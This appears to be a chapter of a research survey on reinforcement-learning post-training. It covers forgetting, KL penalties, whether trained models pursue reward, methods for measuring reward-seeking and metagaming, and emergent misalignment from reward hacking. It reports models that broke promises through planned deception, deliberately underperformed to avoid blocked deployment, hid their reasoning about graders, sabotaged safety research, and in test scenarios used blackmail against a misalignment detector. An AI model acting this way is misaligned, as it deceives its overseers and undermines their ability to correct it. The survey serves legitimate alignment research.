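| Training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
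|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty hardly changed the trade-off between learning and forgetting in most cases. A simpler policy-gradient method without GRPO's advantage estimate learned less but generally forgot little, so neither the penalty nor the advantage estimate seemed responsible for preserving the old abilities.

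Chen and colleagues propose an explanation based on the two directions of KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(target ‖ policy), which penalises the policy for missing any part of the target distribution. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(policy ‖ target), which penalises the policy for producing outputs that are unlikely under the target. People often call the second objective mode-seeking because it can lead the policy to concentrate on one peak of the target and miss others, so one might expect reinforcement learning to cause more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

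Reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than supervised learning in a simulation where the policy was a single bell curve that had to move. When the policy already had two peaks, one for old knowledge and one near the new task, reinforcement learning moved the nearer peak and left the other alone, while supervised learning took probability from the old peak to cover the new target. But reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new target was far enough away. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result for well-separated peaks, assuming that the target of reinforcement learning explicitly includes the old behaviour.

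One result from Chen and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the theory that closeness to the initial policy fully explains forgetting. They sampled answers from the initial policy, discarded the wrong ones and trained on the rest. By the theorem of Shenfeld and colleagues, the full distribution of these correct answers is the closest policy to the initial one that always answers correctly. Yet a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for reinforcement learning. It also moved much further from the initial policy, with a KL divergence of 39.3 against 4.1, so it evidently missed the target distribution. With at most five samples per prompt, it may have fitted the particular answers instead of the distribution behind them. Collecting fresh samples at the start of each pass removed most of the forgetting.

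Across one set of experiments, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes two models that had drifted almost equally far by another measure but kept 83% and 95% of their earlier performance. Supervised training may also do damage by teaching irrelevant details. In the simplified model of *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), fitting the style of correct demonstrations is enough to disturb earlier knowledge.

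These comparisons usually change the objective along with the source of the text. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, September 2026) separated the two by training small models to match a larger model's next-token probabilities. The experiments varied the source of the text, the direction of KL divergence in the loss, and the learning rate. At the lower learning rate, performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points, regardless of the text's source. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11 to 14 points. Training on the small model's own text still helped with harder versions of an arithmetic task, but it did not consistently prevent forgetting.

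Their experiment did not use rewards, and the larger model gave much richer feedback than a single correct answer would, so the result does not overturn the comparison between reinforcement learning and ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, lowering the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning reduced forgetting but also kept it from reaching the same performance. But training a model on its own samples is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the change small.

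Models can forget a lot during reinforcement learning when the tasks are unfamiliar. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on a sequence of five recent tasks chosen to be less familiar to them. The average score of a 4-billion-parameter model on general benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and to 44.9% with supervised fine-tuning.

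### Training as updating on evidence

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the closed-form solution of the KL-penalised objective as Bayes' rule. The base policy π₀ is the prior (the beliefs before seeing the evidence), exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior (the beliefs after seeing it). A smaller β makes the same reward count as stronger evidence.

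Korbak and colleagues argue that, without the KL penalty, the best policy would collapse onto the highest-scoring responses even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They conclude that RLHF succeeds more because it matches a sensible target distribution than because it maximises reward, and note that other methods of matching one also work. They acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some regularities in real training runs, such as reward rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

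In *Interactions with other approaches*, a part of *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues ask what such an update would do to a model that predicts text by many kinds of authors. Under what they call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, training leaves a predictor of text that meets some condition, instead of creating an agent. A reward for helpfulness might give the condition "This is a very helpful AI" or "This is an AI pretending to be helpful", since both fit good performance.

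Suppose the base policy writes as the helpful AI 50 times as often as it writes as the pretender, and their responses to every training prompt score equally well. The factor exp(r/β) is then the same for both, so an exact Bayesian update leaves the ratio at 50 to 1. If the pretender scores slightly higher, perhaps because it attends more closely to what raters like, its share grows. A bound on the reward limits this growth. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an update at β = 0.25 can multiply the pretender's odds by at most e⁴, or about 55.

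Actual training differs from an exact Bayesian update. Hubinger and colleagues point to mode collapse, which such an update would not cause. In mode collapse, a trained model keeps using one successful kind of response and abandons others that might be equally good. Hubinger and colleagues also do not believe that the formal result carries over to training that stops early instead of using an explicit penalty.

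### How far long runs go beyond the base model

Researchers often test what training has added to a model by letting it try each problem many times and measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, it should therefore improve pass@1 much more than pass@128.

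Many results fit this pattern. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* cites an earlier study in which standard RLVR often improved pass@1 without extending the range of problems the model could solve given many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the narrowing to problems the base model rarely solves. In the example above, a group of 16 training attempts has an 85% chance of containing no success, so training seldom reinforces the solution, and updates for other problems may erase it. Keeping the policy close to the base model on such problems improved success on both single and repeated attempts.

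*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that models lose solutions during reinforcement learning, and that replaying earlier successes preserves more solutions. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model forget parts of the task it is being trained on, by concentrating it on the solutions it already samples often.

The base model's reasoning range is not a fixed limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* reports that training with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond it. A curriculum usually moves from easier problems to harder ones, and can provide successes where the original policy had none. Pass@k also cannot prove that the base model lacked an ability, since a larger k might have revealed it.

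### The argument from closeness

These findings suggest a reassuring argument about unintended goals. The counting argument treats many possible goals as live options, but reinforcement learning starts from what the base policy already does. The argument has three premises:

- Harmful unintended goals rarely guide the base policy's responses.
- Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the policy samples.
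- The trained policy stays close to the base policy.

If all three hold, training should seldom produce a harmful goal, even one that would earn high reward. This would weaken premise 1 of the general argument, since training could not reach most of the goals that earn high reward.

How much protection rarity gives depends on how rare the behaviour is. The penalty alone is weak protection, even at million-to-one odds. A reward gap of nearly 14β makes up for those odds, which is only 0.69 at β = 0.05. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model learns this gap if raters prefer the rarer response two times in three. The need to sample the response protects more, because a run of 100,000 samples has only about a 10% chance of including a one-in-a-million response. Neither the penalty nor the need for sampling gives much protection against a tendency that appears in 1% of responses.

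Pretraining probably makes many unwanted tendencies at least that common on some prompts, because the training text includes flatterers, liars and fictional villains. Reinforcement learning would only have to make such a character more likely, not build its goal from nothing. Experiments where narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour are one example, and sycophancy is a milder one, since the Claude 2 policy was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. The first premise is more convincing for an elaborate, years-long plan to gain power than for a habit that is common in human writing.

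Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a KL penalty can fail even if developers trust the people whose behaviour the base policy imitates. The base policy only predicts what those people would do. Limited evidence cannot rule out every bad action, so the base policy has to give some probability to actions they would never take. An optimiser can then choose these actions without incurring a prohibitive KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues prove that the penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the base policy is an ideal Bayesian predictor. They considered the systems of 2024 too weak to show precisely this failure, though an experiment with a fine-tuned language model suggested that it could matter in practice. They propose replacing the rule in their title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

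A KL penalty would rule out a response completely only if the base model gave it a probability of exactly zero, because the KL divergence would then be infinite, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes. Language models usually give every possible response some probability, however small, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

The second premise is more accurate for a single training step than for a whole run. Each update uses samples from the latest version of the policy, so small changes accumulate. If each update raises the odds of a behaviour by 1%, 1,400 updates raise them more than a millionfold. Training can also change behaviour that was never sampled, because all responses depend on the same weights. For example, reinforcing a confident tone on history questions may produce a confident tone on medical ones.

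The third premise usually concerns the training prompts, but goal misgeneralisation concerns new situations. An average KL divergence of 0.01 could mean a tiny change on every prompt, or a change of 10 on one prompt in a thousand and none on the rest. Luo and colleagues prove a bound that shows where closeness would have to hold. For rewards between 0 and 1, the change in average reward on an earlier task is at most

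√(K / 2),

where K is the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one over whole responses to that task's prompts. A K of 0.02 limits the change to 0.1, while at a K of 2 the bound no longer excludes anything. Measuring K on the current task's prompts gives no such guarantee unless the two sets of prompts are similar. In their experiments, a penalty on the current prompts reduced learning without reliably reducing forgetting.

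Staying close to the starting model can also preserve what developers want to keep. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that when researchers fine-tuned models on school maths, scores for safety and helpfulness fell as the models moved further from their starting point, though less in larger models. A later training stage that stays close is more likely to keep good behaviour from earlier stages and, by the same reasoning, bad tendencies too. Most of the forgetting experiments measured abilities, but a model can keep its knowledge of history or its skill at programming while its goals change.

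The argument is weakest for long training runs. PPO limits the size of each update but not the total distance from the base policy, and newer methods such as DAPO and GSPO leave out the KL penalty, as Luo and colleagues note. Even with a KL penalty of 0.05, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained by Chen and colleagues moved far from its starting point on arithmetic puzzles, reaching a KL divergence of 70.6, compared with 2.6 on following instructions. Its average score on other tasks did not fall, so a large movement on one task need not damage abilities elsewhere.

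The argument from closeness is therefore strongest when preference training is short, the penalty is substantial, and the harmful goal would require behaviour that the base policy almost never shows. It is weaker for agents trained for a long time on difficult tasks. Developers use curricula and extended practice to teach these agents to do what the base model could not, and the same training gives unintended goals more opportunity to develop.

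## Whether trained models pursue the reward itself

Getting a high score is one goal consistent with the training record of every task. A policy that pursues the score behaves well wherever the grader rewards good behaviour, so its training results don't reveal the problem. Researchers have long debated whether reinforcement learning tends to produce such policies, and the training of a large language model provided some direct evidence in 2026.

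### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In policy-gradient training, a reward is a number that scales an update to the weights, and the update makes the computations behind a rewarded action more likely to run again. Many people expected that a capable agent trained on reward would end up wanting reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this expectation comes largely from the everyday meaning of the word.

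Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is mostly processing information about rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later work out that the button causes the updates. But thoughts about the button never led to a reward, so training has not given it a tendency to press the button. It may even have a reason not to, since the resulting updates would gradually train it to press the button instead of picking up rubbish.

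An obvious objection to Turner's view is that training selects for high reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. Selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. In the mazes where every door is red, training favours "reach a door" and "reach something red" as much as "get the reward". Here premise 1 of the general argument, that many goals earn high reward, is reassuring, because getting the reward is only one of those goals.

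One objection is that an agent might still happen to think "putting rubbish away leads to reward" early in training and have that thought reinforced. Turner replies that an agent in a blue room might equally well think "putting rubbish away leads to a blue wall", and that nobody worries about this.

Turner sets a demanding standard for a reward optimiser, which must reliably choose reward over completing the task when it can have only one. Turner expects that generally intelligent agents may come to care about reward to some extent, as some people do, but reward will not be their main motive.

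The choice of algorithm matters too. Value iteration, which keeps a table of how much reward can follow from each state, provably finds the policy with the most reward if its conditions hold. Turner considers those conditions irrelevant to real agents, which cannot try everything. Turner later limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which learn from the actions they try without predicting the consequences. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, cites the essayist Gwern's opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the disagreement.

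### Why a language model might track its grader

The reply about blue walls works best for an agent that learns from scratch. Pretraining exposes a language model to text about reinforcement learning, unit tests and exam marking before it gets its first reward, so it will sometimes write reasoning about how its answer will score. If that reasoning leads to better-scoring answers, training can reinforce it. Turner acknowledges not having analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model.

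Turner also concedes that a broad range of tasks might favour thinking about reward. Such thinking can help with both mazes and sonnets, whereas a habit for solving mazes helps only with mazes. As a rough calculation, suppose training covers M kinds of task. On each kind, the policy succeeds 10% of the time through a habit specific to it and 0.01% of the time by reasoning about the grader. Under the simple policy-gradient rule from the previous section, the score of a successful response rises in proportion to how often the policy already gives it. Each specific habit gains from one kind of task, while reasoning about the grader gains from all M, provided that learning on one task carries over to the rest. If M exceeds 1,000, reasoning about the grader starts out growing faster than any of the habits, even though it is initially a thousand times rarer on each kind of task.

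*Physics of RL*, an essay on how reward-seeking might emerge, reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model, in which sufficiently diverse training makes reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at first. A commenter on the essay notes that this result depends on updates transferring between environments. The commenter adds that a model that thinks about reward may find strategies it would not otherwise have tried, so this way of thinking could improve quickly even if it worked badly at the start.

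Turner answers that varied training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities as for pursuing the reward itself. That is true, but neither this argument nor a toy model can establish which of the two the inductive bias favors.

### What counts as reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test, or a monitor that watches a released model.

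This is a much weaker property than being a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. It comes in degrees and can vary with the situation. A model might follow simple habits for pleasing users in ordinary conversation but reason explicitly about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training.

Reward-seeking is also different from reward hacking. A model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped is hacking its reward, but it may do so out of habit, without any concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model may never hack if it expects its grader to reward honest work.

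Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seekers. A terminal reward-seeker wants the grader's approval for its own sake. An instrumental one wants approval as a means to something else, such as keeping training from changing its goals. Carlsmith's schemer, which performs well in training in order to gain power later, is instrumental. The definition of a reward-seeker covers both kinds, because both adjust their behaviour to the grader while a grader is present.

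Ordinary training cannot separate a reward-seeker from a model that does what its developers intend. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels was enough to correct the agent, because those levels rewarded reaching the coin but not reaching the end of the level. New examples don't correct a reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly, because it does whatever each example rewards and never gets the low score that would change it. If the grader is wrong about an example, the reward-seeker scores higher than the model that does as intended, so training favors reward-seeking.

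### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To tell the two apart, researchers have to change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. The easy way is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models may disbelieve it or recognise it as a test. When Højmark and colleagues tried this, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote its code in the user's preferred style. Another model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that, so its apparent loyalty to users was reward-seeking.

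They therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos, transcripts and textbook pages set in a world where some claim is true. The model under study trains on them with the same next-token loss as in pretraining, after which it tends to treat the claim as true. The documents described only what various parties reward or prefer. They did not depict AI models acting on those preferences, because the model under study might have imitated that behavior.

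In the first version of the experiment, Højmark and colleagues gave a model documents about the preferences of a single party and measured how far its behaviour shifted. The test failed because the shift was about the same whichever party the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must approve of the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to help users might copy a grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

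The final version forces a choice. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers style f and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite. A second copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped. The measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite).

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows the other party has a negative gap. For averages, the researchers use the difference in log-odds because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

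The first experiments covered three minor choices of Python style: whether to build lists with a list comprehension or an explicit loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail. The parties were a fictional OpenAI grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and European law, which served as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code. Each copy of the model trained on 9,200 documents, or about 20 million tokens, divided equally between two of these parties.

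### The results for o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the training of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The checkpoints came from reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style features and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

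On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the grader was set against the users, the leadership or European law. The gaps within pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little.

The effect grew clearly on short Python problems and on a task called Broken Promises, but the evidence was mixed on a set of larger programming exercises and a set of ethical dilemmas, where some gaps stayed flat or shrank slightly. The researchers do not know why the results differed, but the latter two sets of tasks may provoke less reward-seeking, or the models may have recalled the documents less often while working on them.

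The next experiment tested honesty, because a preference about quotation marks is harmless. In Broken Promises, the model has to finish a coding task with a tool that requires administrator rights. To get those rights, it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool, so it can finish the task only by breaking its promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other set swapped these two preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

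| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief roughly doubled the odds of breaking the promise in the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and planned what it called "explicit deception". The researchers picked this example for its clarity, so it does not show how common such reasoning is.

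The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had trained on any of the documents, so the documents behind the 87% figure did not teach it to lie. The other set did change its behavior. Learning that the grader rewards honesty was enough to make the model keep its word, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. In the early checkpoint, both sets lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, whatever the grader preferred.

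The result was similar on a second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The gap between the two sets of documents was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

### How far to trust the measurement

A gap could grow even if reward-seeking did not. Later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or reason at greater length and so have more chances to recall them. The steady gaps between the other parties only partly address this possibility. If a model cares equally about users and the leadership, their influences cancel out however well it has absorbed the documents, but a constant preference for the grader would become more visible as absorption improved. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations separately and concluded that none of them adequately accounts for the change.

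They also tested the method on models they had trained to have specific motives. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On the short Python problems, the method identified the right target for all three. For example, when the version trained to please the grader chose between compact expressions and loops, the grader came out 81 points ahead of users.

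On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this more to the version than to the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new motive least firmly. It still favoured users more than the original did. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers could reach it only because they knew what the version had been trained to do. With an unfamiliar model, the same result would have looked like a preference for the grader.

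A further check used models that Redwood Research, a separate organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. When the models chose between expressions and loops, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 points for the original.

Several limits remain, most of which Højmark and colleagues list themselves:

- They adjusted the documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the settings did not suit it.
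- Most of the tasks are short. Models sometimes failed to use what they had learned from the documents in complicated settings, which are the ones that matter most for safety.
- The gap compares the grader with one other party at a time. Something outside the comparison, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the model more than either.
- Fine-tuning produces a new model, and the documents may have changed more than the beliefs they were meant to change.
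- The trend comes from a single training run.

The method may also stop working on more capable models, if they notice that someone has implanted the beliefs.

### Models that reason about being graded

The method measures what a model does, but many models also write about graders in their reasoning. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that is outside the task's scenario. For example, a model asked to falsify a log might speculate that a language model will score its answer for believability, although the task doesn't mention a score. Metagaming does not imply reward-seeking, since a model can think about its grader and then ignore it.

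Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied the same stretch of o3's training. The share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense also increased on capability tests and on tasks where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase. By the end, the model was using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be judging it, which made this reasoning hard to find by searching for obvious terms.

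As the model reasoned more about graders, its rate of misbehaviour rose or stayed about as high as before in many of the alignment tests. On a test where the model could give a safety board false answers about its power-seeking, for example, the rate was high throughout and ended near where it began. The model's reasoning did change on that test, but the change would matter mainly when no grader was present or the model misjudged what the grader would reward. Successful reward hacking remained very rare in this part of the training.

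Later alignment training reduced metagaming much more on one task than on another. Between the late checkpoint and the released model, the share of responses with metagaming fell from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible coding task and from 54.9% to 2.7% on the log-falsification task, where misbehaviour also fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether these drops on the log-falsification task occurred because the model learned to be honest for good reasons or because it learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader.

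Results from other models suggest that some of this reasoning is unwritten. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor that reads the network's internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. In a summary of their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they caution that these findings concern awareness of graders and do not measure reward-seeking directly.

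Awareness of this kind also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of test runs in September 2026, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra remarked on being tested in 41% to 51% of samples. Apollo had only three days for the tests, and concluded that the low falsification rate was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

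### Thinking about the next update

A model that pursues only its score on the present task has no reason to consider how training will change it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned that a bad action taken now could be reinforced and become more likely later, or considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future. Højmark and Newman were running standard behavioural tests and had not tried to elicit such reasoning, and the tasks where it appeared did not mention training.

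They call this update-aware reasoning. Deceptive alignment depends on it, because an agent has no reason to hide its goal during training unless it understands that training could change that goal.

In the cases Højmark and Newman describe, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals its developers would want, such as not becoming a model that misbehaves. The same reasoning would protect a bad goal equally well. Their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. They base this on reading many transcripts of the model's behaviour, and testing it would require looking at checkpoints from GLM-5.3's training.

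### What this means for RLHF

None of these experiments isolates the effect of RLHF. The o3 checkpoints had been trained with reinforcement learning to improve capabilities, and the fictional grader in the documents scored code in RLVR. Preference training is usually shorter, often has a KL penalty, and covers conversations that give the policy fewer clues about how it will be scored. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, though they suggest that a chatbot trained with RLHF might be most aware of what earns reward in conversation.

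In conversation, though, it is harder to tell whether a policy is trying to please the reward model or the user, because both aims mostly lead to the same behaviour. Sycophancy could come from either. Contrasting documents could in principle separate the two motives, for example by describing a reward model that favours short answers and users who prefer long ones, but so far the method has mainly been applied to code.

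Released models can also lean towards the grader. The released version of gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points on short Python problems before anyone trained it to cheat, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 had a gap of only 2. However, the documents were all about OpenAI, so they may have had less effect on Kimi.

Reward-seeking probably matters most for RLHF when preference or safety training is applied to a model that has already learned to track graders. Rewarding such a model for honesty might make it more honest, or might only teach it that this grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues cite some early evidence for the second possibility from a 2025 study by several of the same researchers, in which training against scheming generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Such an effect would strengthen premise 4 of the general argument, that later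 training does not correct the error, even if the model had no plan to resist correction.

### For its own sake?

The o3 results count against the strongest reading of Turner's essay, that reward shapes a policy but plays no part in its reasons for acting. The late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed would earn reward. In one condition it abandoned its task, against the wishes of the company's leadership, apparently because the grader preferred honesty. That comes close to choosing reward without task completion, which is half of Turner's test.

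But the results do not establish that the model values reward itself. It may seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. Or it may have neither motive, only a habit of working out what counts as a correct answer and giving it. Any of the three would produce a large gap. Turner's prediction that reward will be at most a secondary motive is also hard to test with a method that compares the grader with only one other party.

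Schoen and Nitishinskaya think it may be hard to say definitively whether a model reasons about oversight for terminal or instrumental reasons. These reasons lead to different behavior only when a high score would make the model lose something else it wants. In one of their tests with this conflict, the model learns that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions will block its deployment, so a model that cares only about its score should still answer correctly. The late o3 checkpoint deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples and the released o3 in 10.8%. The released model seemed at least partly motivated by the consequences for its deployment or its abilities.

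In a minority of cases, then, something other than the score on the questions seems to have guided the released model. Even these cases are ambiguous, because a model that suspects it is being tested may be guessing that a hidden grader rewards underperformance. Reasoning about being evaluated increased over training in the original setup, but not in the variant where a low score would block deployment. The model's reasoning about its graders evidently depends on what it stands to gain or lose. This fits an instrumental motive, but it also fits a terminal reward-seeker trying to work out which answer its grader rewards.

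## How learning to exploit a reward affects other behaviour

When a model learns to cheat on coding tests, developers can fix the flaw in the tests. The problem is harder if learning to cheat also changes the model's behaviour where cheating was never rewarded. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds. In the experiment that introduced the term, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

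That model trained on ready-made examples of insecure code. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces the exploit itself and the reward strengthens it, so the effects on other behaviour could differ.

### Characters and habits

One explanation is that a model learns during pretraining which behaviours go together. In ordinary text, people who fake test results often lie about other things too, so a reward that makes faking more likely may also make the model more likely to act like such people in other ways. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom suggest that a model may infer from its own bad behaviour that it is bad in general.

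Treating reinforcement learning as a Bayesian update, as Korbak and colleagues do, gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose the base policy writes as a conscientious assistant 99% of the time and as an unscrupulous one 1% of the time. Suppose also that training keeps only the responses that exploit the tests, in their original proportions.

| How the exploit appears | Conscientious assistant uses it | Unscrupulous assistant uses it | Unscrupulous share after training |
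|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cheating | 0.1% | 50% | 83% |
| A common shortcut | 5% | 50% | 9% |
| Allowed by the prompt | 50% | 50% | 1% |

All three trained policies exploit the tests every time, but only the first has become a mostly unscrupulous assistant. Real training departs from an exact update, so the percentages themselves mean little. On this account, the effect on other behaviour depends on what using an exploit implies about the assistant.

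A rival explanation is that the model learns a routine, such as ending the program before the tests run, and applies it to prompts that look like coding tests. Golechha and colleagues suspect that this happened in some of their experiments. Their environments offered only three exploits, and memorising these may be simpler than learning a general tendency to look for exploits. A routine also seems more likely than a decision because a model that Golechha and colleagues released still cheated in 20 out of 20 attempts after one reader deleted all its written reasoning.

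The model might also learn to pursue its grader's approval, as the late o3 checkpoint seemed to do. If the model has learned an unscrupulous character, it should misbehave even when it gains nothing from doing so. If it has learned a routine, the routine should appear only on tasks like those in training. If it has learned to pursue approval, it should misbehave wherever it expects misbehaviour to score well.

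In a preliminary study, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but did not demonstrate it. Reward hacking went up or down depending on the documents. A learned routine cannot explain this result, because the documents gave the models no exploit to copy. Evidently, what a model has read about its own character can change its behaviour.

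### Misbehaviour that nobody rewarded

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Golechha and colleagues, who later reproduced the paper's experiment, describe its design. The model first learned about several exploits, either from hints in the prompt or from synthetic documents. It then trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments, where the exploits worked. One exploit made every comparison in a test return equal. Another ended the program with a success code before any test ran, and a third changed the test report so that failures counted as passes.

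In one experiment, models that learned to hack their reward also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, which compares this experiment with later ones, describes the effect as strong and consistent across all evaluations. It lists preventing the hacking as one of the measures that worked.

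The environments came from Anthropic's normal training, but the researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits. The experiment therefore shows what can happen after a model learns to hack, but not how often an ordinary training run would teach it to.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found the same pattern in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They changed the tests for 103 coding problems so that a correct program would fail, gave the model hints about exploits, and trained it for a single pass with GRPO. Misalignment rose at about the time hacking began, and it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack.

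The measure averaged ten scores. Eight came from simulated conversations and the other two came from test scenarios. In one scenario, the model learned that its company was about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI, and it had information it could use for blackmail to stop the installation. In the other, the model was a trading assistant whose role would expand if one more human manager broke the rules, and it could invent a violation. Neither scenario resembles passing a coding test, so a memorised routine does not easily explain the increase.

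Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute got weaker results in March 2026 from four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. With hints in the prompt, all four learned to hack under most settings, but their wider misbehaviour varied. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials, while only 2.5% of its answers to the questions from Betley's original study were misaligned. In a second run with a different random seed, the model framed a colleague in 39% of trials. In one setting, the largest model became less misaligned.

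Some of the difference may come from the scoring. Golechha and colleagues replaced the original judges because they had counted garbled or evasive answers from small models as misaligned. They also suggest that open models may associate reward hacking with immorality less strongly than Claude does, or have a weaker self-concept. In the worked example, this would move a model from the first row towards the second. They think more varied exploits might also produce more misalignment, but Jose and Stastny saw a clear effect with simple exploits, so a lack of variety is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

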